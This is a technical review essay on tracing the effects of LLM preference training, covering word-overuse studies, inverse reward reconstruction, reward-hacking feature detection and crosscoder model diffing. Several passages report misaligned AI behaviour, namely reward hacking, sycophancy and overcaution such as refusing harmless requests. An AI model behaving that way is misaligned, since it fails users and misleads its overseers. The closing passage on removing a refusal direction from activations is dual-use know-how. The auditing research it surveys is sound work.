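Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to find out why models from different developers reuse the same words in their stories. They collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

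Only the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 model had public training data. The table gives the frequency of three of the words per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Recent novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

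The words are most common in the post-training fiction, but still far rarer there than in the generated stories. Of 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contain at least one of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data.

The higher shares in the later stages suggest that those stages may have caused the effect, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO comparison. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, training on the comparisons may do little to make lighthouses more likely.

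The overall share may also be a poor guide to what SFT teaches. Most of the post-training stories come from real ChatGPT conversations, and many are fan fiction. A story requested about a particular cartoon character is unlikely to include Elias. Among stories written for requests that give no details, the share with lighthouses could be much higher.

A slight preference could also greatly amplify a rare kind of story. Suppose the SFT model used one of the 11 words in 3% of its stories. At β = 0.05, a reward advantage of about 0.27 would raise this to 88.3%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, graders with that preference would choose such a story over one without those words only 57% of the time.

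Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the safer lighthouse stories, but they did not retrain a model to test this. The study found documents that could have taught the pattern, but it did not check whether the pattern would disappear without them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore go too far in describing it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

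### "Delve", "nuanced" and human feedback

Chatbots' overuse of words such as "delve" has prompted similar investigations. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the tuned model, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The exact percentage increase for "nuanced", 8,342%, is unreliable because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the base model's 2.3 million words. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its output than in the human-written abstracts.

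To test whether human feedback could be responsible, Juzek and Ward recruited people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire graders. The participants compared pairs of abstracts similar in length and content, one of which contained many more of the overused words. They chose that one in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

At β = 0.05, a preference of 52.4 to 47.6 would multiply the odds by about 7 at the optimum. Human feedback could therefore make such wording several times as common, but it less clearly explains the words whose use rose most. By the same formula, the rise in "nuanced" would require a preference of roughly 56%, but when the abstract with more overused words included "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Typicality bias doesn't explain the rise either, because the base model rarely used the word.

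By then, participants may have learned to associate "nuanced" with chatbots. In the pair's earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), people slightly preferred abstracts without the overused words, perhaps because they had become wary of "delve". New ratings may be poor evidence of what graders preferred before these words became notorious.

The difference between the base and tuned models also includes the effects of SFT. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause and note that instruction tuning is not known to cause overuse of words. But in Tülu 3, SFT alone was enough to teach the model the phrase "I hope it is correct". Counting the overused words after each training stage would help show which stage causes the overuse.

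### Preferences that a reward model inherits

Even if a reward model clearly favours a word, the preference may not have come from the graders. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the choice of language model affects the scores.

One study examined ten leading reward models built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based ones favored words about individual achievement and autonomy, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between two reward models that the same developer had trained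 on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped. Roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to reduce the gap, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many. Before any preference training, Llama and Gemma already had the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

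One-word answers are an unusual test, and the gap may be smaller for ordinary replies. But the result suggests a check for when a reward model favours a particular word or style. An investigator can train a second reward model on the same comparisons but start from a different language model. If the second model lacks the preference, the graders' choices alone are unlikely to explain it.

### Attribution methods can find the wrong answers

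Searching for a word can trace a habit like mentioning goblins, but not one like overconfidence, which has no single marker. Gradient-based attribution could in principle trace both. It compares the parameter change that each training example causes with the change that would make the habit more likely, and attributes the habit mainly to examples whose changes point in a similar direction.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution methods on a habit with a known cause. The experiment used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". A short round of SFT introduced the link. During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, about half of the answers could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". The attribution methods then had to identify the answers that had earned the bonus.

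The attribution methods' precision was more than four times chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any information about the habit, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance across three seeds and beat the best attribution method on two of them. GRPO learns only from groups with unequal rewards, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so large gradients marked the steps where the model had learned anything, whether or not it was the habit. Among the early steps that did produce an update, no method was more than slightly better than chance.

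That first test recorded one gradient per step, so it couldn't separate the answers within a step. Nautiyal also computed a gradient for each answer, using new samples from the saved models. Once this analysis controlled for each answer's probability under the model, the results varied from seed to seed. One model scored 0.62 with one set of samples and 0.53 with another, where 0.5 is chance.

Retraining showed the cause much more clearly. In an earlier, closely matched setup, removing the answers that had earned the bonus lowered the rate of "QZXBT" on test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points for the three seeds. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other answers had no effect. The model was small and the habit artificial, so other methods or habits may give better results. Still, an attribution score needs to beat a ranking by gradient size before it counts as evidence, and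 the result should hold across several seeds.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Retraining without the suspected cause can also create new side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and added a penalty for long answers, since reward models often favour length. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

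Hedging takes extra words, which may explain the rise in confidence. The weaker of the two penalties was 0.04 per token, so a three-token hedge such as "I think that" would lower the reward by 0.12. With the β of 0.02 used in the experiment, this penalty alone would divide the odds of the hedged version by about 400 at the optimum. Training stopped well short of that optimum, but even a partial move towards it would make hedging less likely.

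Researchers usually check a corrected reward model by scoring a fixed set of answers to see whether the bias has gone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can rule out this kind of substitution, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. The effect of a reward also depends on what the reference model tends to write. A length penalty reduces hedging in a model whose hedged answers are longer, but it could reduce overconfidence in a model whose overconfident answers are longer. The reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers would be the same in both cases.

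Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published attempts to correct reward or preference biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed one bias without creating or worsening another. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward with at least two reference models, then measuring answer quality, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the goblin case, this would mean checking for new verbal tics as well as counting mentions of creatures.

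### An order of work

The lighthouse stories would be a good candidate for a complete trace, because Olmo 3's training data and intermediate models are public. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Locate the concentration. Ask the base, SFT, DPO and final models for stories, using both bare requests and requests that specify a setting, and find the stage at which lighthouses become common.
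2. Compare rewards on matched outputs. Replace the lighthouse with a windmill, or Elias with another name, and score both versions with any reward used at that stage. For DPO, compare how often the words appear in preferred and rejected stories.
3. Remove the suspected cause. If DPO is the suspect, leave out the 548 comparisons whose preferred story contains one of the 11 words. For a control, leave out 548 other story comparisons at random.
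4. Retrain. Start both versions from the same SFT model and use several seeds.
5. Measure again. Count the lighthouses, but also find the new most common setting and check properties such as length and stated confidence.

If lighthouses become rare only in the first version, the comparisons missing from it helped make lighthouses common. But if half of that version's stories are now set in a windmill, the comparisons explain why the model had favoured lighthouses, but not why it uses so few settings. Something else must have caused that narrowing, perhaps the remaining data or the optimizer.

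## Reconstructing the reward from the tuned model's behaviour

Tracing a habit in this way requires training data and intermediate models. For most models, an outside investigator has only the finished version and perhaps an earlier one. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is designed for this situation. It searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward.

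Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each answer to each prompt. Many rewards fit any one policy, and some explain nothing. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

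### What the log-ratio identifies

An agent that only maximizes its reward always takes the best action, so its behaviour shows which action is best but not how the others compare. With entropy regularization, a bonus for spreading probability over many actions, the agent takes every action sometimes and better ones more often, so its behaviour reveals more about how the actions compare.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are compatible with such an agent's policy π. For every choice of a function v, which gives the value of being in each state s, exactly one reward fits:

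$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here λ is the strength of the bonus, γ is the discount on future rewards and T is the probability that action a leads to state s'. Even if we know the policy exactly, one number per state remains unknown.

When a chatbot writes one answer and stops, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and there is no next state, so the last term disappears. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty of strength β turns log π into log(π/π_ref), which gives the implicit reward plus an unknown constant for each prompt. A choice among eleven numbers has eleven unknown rewards but only ten independent probabilities, because the probabilities sum to one. Repeating the training with a different β or reference model wouldn't reveal the constant, since adding the same amount to every answer's reward never changes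 the optimum.

The ambiguity is larger if we treat each token as a separate action, because every partial answer then has its own unknown value. Suppose graders like answers that end with a joke, and answers that begin with "Well" usually end with one. The tuned model will begin with "Well" more often, so that token will have a positive log-ratio even though the reward was for the joke. Log-ratios for whole answers avoid this problem.

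Treating the log-ratio as a reward also assumes that developers trained the tuned model from the reference model with a reverse KL penalty or DPO, and that training ended close to the optimum. The reward must have applied directly to the kind of prompt in question, because otherwise the log-ratio may reflect the effects of training on other prompts.

### Learning to pick out the tuned model's answer

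Calculating a log-ratio requires both models' probabilities, which developers often don't provide. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the log-ratio from samples alone. It gives both models the same prompt and collects one answer from the tuned model and four from the reference model. A separate network scores the five answers, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training this network raises the probability it assigns to the tuned model's answer.

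By Bayes' rule, the best possible scorer gives each answer a score equal to its log-ratio plus a constant. In the random-number example with β = 0.1, preference optimization raised the probability of 7 from 15% to 57% and roughly halved that of every other number. If the five candidates are one 7 and four other numbers, the 7 is 7.4 times as likely as each of the others to be the tuned model's answer, so its probability is 65%. To match this probability, the scorer must score 7 higher than the others by log 7.4, or 2. Multiplying by β gives 0.2, which is 7's advantage in the original reward.

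Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models, using Llama-2-7B as the reference model. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction describes 0.89 as the minimum, but only one of the five reached it. The reconstructed and true rewards agreed about which of two answers was better in 84% to 88% of cases. The disagreements probably involve answers with similar rewards. These cases matter for off-target properties, because at a low β a small gap in reward can have a large effect.

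They also trained new models from the reference model, using the reconstructed rewards and the original training settings. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the retrained model's answers beat the original tuned model's 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were even. In a comparison of methods, the average true reward rose from 2.15 for the reference model to 4.41 for the retrained one, closing 94% of the gap to the original tuned model's 4.55.

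The models' output distributions matched less closely. The KL divergence from the original tuned model was 0.046 for the reference model and 0.024 for the retrained one, so about half the divergence remained. Some of that remainder could be in off-target properties, since a judge of answer quality wouldn't notice if the retrained model favoured a different number when asked for a random one.

Successful retraining also doesn't show that a reward caused the original behaviour. With davinci and text-davinci-002, for example, a model trained on the scorer's output should learn to choose 97, even though text-davinci-002's preference for 97 came from supervised fine-tuning.

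### Breaking the reward into features

A reconstructed reward is a neural network, so an investigator has to analyse it further to tell what it rewards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Beigi and colleagues apply one to the layer just before the score. Because the score is a linear function of the activations in that layer, it is approximately a sum of contributions, one from each active feature.

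The next step looks for features behind reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its reward. It requires roughly 100 to 500 examples that people have already identified as hacked. For each feature i, the suspicion score is

$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where H̄ᵢ is the feature's average contribution on the hacked examples, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary ones. The method flags features that raise the reward on hacked examples and have a score above 2.

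Suppose a feature for unnecessary caveats usually contributes 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.7 on the hacked examples. Its score is 3, so the method flags it. A feature for answering the question might contribute 1.4 on ordinary examples, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 1.5 on the hacked ones. This feature adds more to the reward, but its score is only 0.33.

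For a model with a bias towards long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which Beigi and colleagues grouped into wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19 features related to refusals, hedging and mentions of safety. Further training with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. Penalizing the features therefore helped change the behaviour, but this doesn't prove that the original reward favoured them.

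This approach could help explain a side effect that someone has already noticed. For example, OpenAI could have supplied answers that mentioned goblins and looked for features with unusually high contributions. The approach is less suited to finding unknown side effects, because the choice of hacked examples determines which features stand out.

### Several rewards can fit equally well

An earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), used smaller models and a simpler target. It trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, then tried to recover the reward. It kept the language model's internal representation of each text fixed and trained one linear layer to score non-toxic text above toxic text. The recovered rewards classified sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy.

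Retraining with the recovered rewards gave about the same toxicity as training with the original reward. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before preference optimization, 6.7% after it and 6.2% after retraining. The result for the larger model is less informative, because the original training had reduced toxicity only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

Joselowitz and colleagues sorted the training examples into toxic and non-toxic before fitting the reward. The procedure could therefore learn to detect toxicity from these labels without inferring from the tuned model's behaviour that training had targeted toxicity. An investigator who doesn't know the target can't sort the examples this way.

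Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's recovered reward during training. Eight of these classified sentences about equally well, but some gave large rewards to harmless sentences and others gave large penalties to toxic ones. They consider this variety a strength because developers can choose the version that suits their needs, but it is a problem for someone trying to find out which reward was used.

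*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, and the distribution starts with every weight centred on zero. The method treats the tuned model's answer to each prompt as preferred to the reference model's and updates the weights with the Bradley–Terry model. This is mathematically close to the scoring method in *IR3*, but with one reference answer instead of four.

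The experiments used models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. On toxicity, the average reward correctly identified the tuned model's text in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both. Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't reach 100%, because the tuned model and the model it is compared with sometimes write similar text.

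Bou and colleagues also split the data into five rounds, using the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. The final distribution was much narrower than after a single round, which they take as evidence that the true reward had become easier to identify. But accuracy was almost the same, at 75.2% after five rounds and 76.0% after one. With exact Bayesian updating, splitting the same data into rounds would not change the final distribution, so the narrowing must come from additional data, the approximate updating method, or both. The narrowing also doesn't show that the true reward is among those considered.

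Retraining gives better evidence that the later rounds helped. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic language by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original reward. The first round's reward came from comparisons between texts by two fairly fluent models, and was a poor guide to text that neither would normally write.

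### Choosing too early a reference model

These methods attribute every difference between two models to the reward. If the reference model predates SFT, they will also attribute the effects of SFT to it:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}.$$

Only the first term on the right can be the implicit reward from preference optimization.

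In the following invented example, SFT teaches a model to begin its answers with "Sure!", and preference optimization then makes it hedge less. The last two columns show the reward advantage an investigator would infer for each trait at β = 0.1, depending on the reference model.

| Trait | Base | SFT | Tuned | Inferred advantage, SFT reference | Inferred advantage, base reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
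| Begins with "Sure!" | 1% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Contains a hedge | 30% | 30% | 10% | −0.13 | −0.13 |

With the base model as the reference, "Sure!" seems to have influenced the reward far more than hedging did, though "Sure!" had no effect on the reward. The scorer in *IR3* would have the same problem, because it might learn to recognize the tuned model by its headings and bullet points, or by its tendency to stop when the answer is complete.

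*IR3* and *Insights from the Inverse* use SFT models as the reference, while *The Alignment Auditor* describes its reference models as SFT or base models. For a released model, the SFT version is often unavailable. An investigator could estimate how much its absence matters by comparing the reward inferred using Olmo 3's base model as the reference with the reward inferred using its SFT model.

### Ambiguities that more samples can't remove

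*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses what IRL can recover with unlimited data under three standard assumptions about how an agent's policy depends on its reward. Under the two that allow noisy choices, the policy determines the reward well enough to rank all policies correctly, as long as the environment stays the same, but under the third, that the agent always acts optimally, it generally doesn't.

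Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in a new one. Suppose users thank a chatbot 80% of the time when it praises them and 30% of the time when it answers plainly. A reward of 1 for being thanked has the same expected value as a reward of 0.8 for praise and 0.3 for a plain answer, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. With users who thank it more often for plain answers, the first reward would favour plain answers and the second would still favour praise.

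Cao and colleagues show that seeing the agent's policy in sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, leaving only a constant unknown. But the agent has to be optimal for the same reward in each environment, so the developers would have to train the chatbot again with new users rather than just show them the trained one.

The assumed link between reward and behaviour can also be wrong. For the two noisy models, Skalse and Abate prove that an investigator who misjudges the amount of noise can still rank policies correctly, but that any other error can make the ranking wrong. In preference training, getting β wrong is similarly harmless because it only rescales the reward. Mistaking a forward KL penalty for a reverse one changes the relative sizes of the reward gaps, which can change the ranking of two policies that mix several answers.

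Even arbitrarily small errors in the measured policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate prove for a broad class of models that includes the two noisy ones. They compare rewards after rescaling them to a common size, so a weak preference in the wrong direction counts as a large error. Their proof relies on almost flat rewards, which they expect to be unusual but which may be common for off-target properties. If chance during training moves 4 from 8.5% to 8.6% and 8 from 8.5% to 8.4%, IRL will infer a higher reward for 4 than for 8.

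*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an agent whose planning may be flawed in unknown ways. It divides the agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. The rise in 7's share from 15% to 57% illustrates this, if we treat the training procedure as the planner.

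| Assumed training procedure | Advantage of 7 at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward with a KL penalty | 0.2 |
| Ignores the reward and raises each probability to the power 4.5, then rescales | Any value, including 0 |
| Minimizes the reward with a KL penalty | −0.2 |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't recover the reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together. Any such program can also generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A planner that ignores its reward and follows the policy nearly reaches this limit, while a realistic account of an agent's goals and mistakes is usually longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the last row of the table, adds almost nothing to the length.

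The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe some of its steps as semi-formal. It also concerns human preferences, and we know more about how preference training works than about how people plan. Developers choose an algorithm that raises the reward, which rules out the last row. Control experiments can measure how much the optimizer sharpens probabilities by itself.

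This knowledge helps us infer the effective objective, but it doesn't solve the same problem for a learned goal. If a tuned model plans, we don't know in advance how it does so or what mistakes it makes, so its answers could come from pursuing one goal well or a different goal badly.

### Using calibration and random choices as checks

Diversity scores and the confidence used to measure calibration both summarize a model's answers. If an investigator already has exact log-ratios for the same prompts, these summaries can't narrow the set of compatible rewards any further. They can still help with interpretation because they bring in outside information, such as which answers are correct or which choices ought to be equally good.

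An investigator could use questions about popular misconceptions to check whether the implicit reward is higher for the correct answer or for the familiar one. However, either result could also be an effect of the optimizer.

Random choices can provide a baseline. If one face of a die appears to have an advantage of 0.3 in the implicit reward, although the developers had no reason to prefer it, then an advantage of 0.2 for one poem over another is weak evidence that graders liked its content. If a single sharpening exponent γ fits many kinds of random choice, the investigator can subtract β(γ − 1) log π_ref from the implicit reward of answers of similar length and examine what is left. This removes sharpening from the estimate but doesn't show whether the sharpening came from typicality bias or from the optimizer.

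None of the three reconstruction studies uses the tuned model's calibration or diversity in this way. *The Alignment Auditor* reports calibration, but only for the inferred reward's predictions of which text is preferable.

The three studies also don't test whether a reconstructed reward matches the true one on prompts far from those used to fit it. Joselowitz and colleagues describe their method as robust to out-of-distribution data, but their experiment varied the proportion of toxic examples among short sentences with the same structure. Bou and colleagues found that uncertainty about the reward rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is largely because their reward is a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights, so its variance grows with the squares of the features, as does the square of their distance measure. The result shows that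 the method can flag unusual text, but it doesn't measure how accurate the reward is on that text.

The experiments in *IR3* would be easy to extend. An investigator could fit the scorer on ordinary requests, then ask both models for random numbers, coin flips and dogs' names, and compare the inferred rewards with the known reward model's scores. The investigator could also calculate the exact log-ratios from the two models' probabilities. If these matched the known reward but the scorer's estimates did not, the scorer would have failed to generalize. If the log-ratios didn't match, a scorer that estimated them perfectly would still recover the wrong reward for these prompts.

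## Comparing the internal representations of base and tuned models

Reward reconstruction works from the tuned model's answers. Researchers who have both models' weights can also compare what happens inside them, which is called model diffing. They run the two models on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. This may show whether a side effect comes from something new in the tuned model or from a stronger version of something the base model already had.

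### One dictionary for two models

A layer produces thousands of numbers per token, few of which mean much alone. A sparse autoencoder, like the one Beigi and colleagues applied to a reconstructed reward, can break these numbers into features. But training a separate autoencoder on each model would give two unrelated lists of features.

A crosscoder learns one list for both models. For a text x, it uses the two models' activations to compute a single strength f_j(x) for each feature j. It then uses these strengths to rebuild each model's activations h:

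$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The vectors d_j are the two models' versions of feature j, and the b terms are constants. If a feature matters only to the chat model, its base vector should shrink to almost nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the lengths of the two vectors with the score

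$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

A feature with a length of 2.0 in the chat model and 1.8 in the base model scores 0.55, which is in the shared range (0.4 to 0.6). A feature with lengths of 2.0 and 0.1 scores 0.975, which is in the chat-only range (above 0.9). Features that score below 0.1 count as base-only.

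### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the chat-only features of a crosscoder trained the original way are not a reliable list of what chat tuning added. The original method minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty equal to a weight λ times the sum of f_j(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖) over all features. The penalty keeps most features inactive, but it can also make a shared feature look chat-only.

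Complete shrinkage happens when the base model uses a feature only weakly. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.4. Minimizing the squared error plus the penalty reduces each contribution by λ/2, or 0.2, but not below zero. The chat contribution becomes 0.8 and the base contribution becomes 0, so the feature counts as chat-only.

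In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features for the two models. If the concept has strength 1 and a vector of length 2 in each model, a single shared feature adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature together also add 2 + 2 = 4, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

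To detect these errors, they found the multiple of each chat-only feature that best explained the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculated one ratio on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to find shrunken features, and another on the part it reconstructed, to find decoupled ones. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed at least one of the two tests.

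The remedy, a training method called BatchTopK, replaces the penalty on length with a limit on the average number of features active at once. Splitting a shared concept into two features now counts as two toward that limit instead of one. Most of the chat-only features this method found passed both tests.

### Whether the chat-specific features cause chat behaviour

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on the model's output. Minder and colleagues tested for this by adding the chat version of selected features to the base model's activations at a middle layer, then passing the result through the rest of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and the real chat model's on 512 conversations.

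Near the start of a reply, where the two models differ most, adding all the features removed 78% of the divergence. Of the 3,176 features with the highest scores, adding the top half removed 50% and adding the bottom half removed 6%. The score therefore identified features that matter, which it did not do with the original training method.

Over whole replies, all the features together removed only 59%. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct removed slightly more, so the dictionary misses much of what distinguishes the chat model.

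Some of the surviving features respond to false statements by the user, the limits of the model's knowledge, the requested length of a reply, questions about the model's own feelings, or particular grounds for refusing. About 40% of the surviving features are active mainly on chat template tokens. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone brought the hybrid at least as close to the chat model as the best half of the features did. This fits Yun and colleagues' finding that the template by itself makes answers less varied.

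Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't show whether training created a feature or made an existing one active in new situations.

### Finding a change without knowing what to look for

Researchers test diffing methods on models they have deliberately altered, for example by fine-tuning them on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that a method much simpler than a crosscoder works well on such models. They ran the original and altered models on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

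These average differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added one of the differences to the activations of a model trained to express a love of cats, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about "cat coffee". An AI agent that received such results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 altered models. An agent without these results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

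The researchers suspect overfitting. Since all the fine-tuning texts share a subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activations, loss on the fine-tuning texts rose. On ordinary text it fell for two of the three models tested, as expected from overfitting. Adding one ordinary text to the training data for each fine-tuning text weakened the traces so much that the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject.

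They found little or no trace after broad chat tuning, and warned that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for broadly tuned ones. Preference training also covers many kinds of requests, so the 91% is probably a poor guide to how well the method would work on preference-trained models. Even a reward with a narrow effect, like the one that favoured goblins, is usually used alongside a lot of other training.

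Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the crosscoder to narrow changes. An ordinary crosscoder gives most of its limited places to features that both models use often, because those do most to reduce the reconstruction error. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and adds the loss

$$\Big\|\,(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}})-\sum_{j\ \text{not shared}} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2,$$

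which trains those features to account for the difference itself.

In all ten altered models, this method found a feature that changed the relevant behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened it. An alternative crosscoder with a reserved set of shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues added the feature to its activations. All ten models had gone through narrow fine-tuning, so the warning about ordinary training applies here too.

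As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every feature that could have differed scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on a similar measure of relative length, so the method found no false differences. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds would be a stricter control, because they differ internally in ways that reveal nothing about the data.

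Crosscoders can also compare models from different developers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model and prevented them from helping to reconstruct the other model. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also found an unanticipated feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls the model's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

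Most of the features reserved for one model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four of five crosscoders, while narrower features about Chinese politics appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Qwen and Llama differ in their pretraining data as well as their tuning, so comparing them can't isolate the effects of preference training.

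### Refusal before and after tuning

A large change in behaviour need not involve a new mechanism. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that models learn to do this during chat tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

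To look for the mechanism, Kissane and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The result is a refusal direction r. They could remove it from any activation h, using the unit vector r̂ that points the same way:

$$h\leftarrow h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

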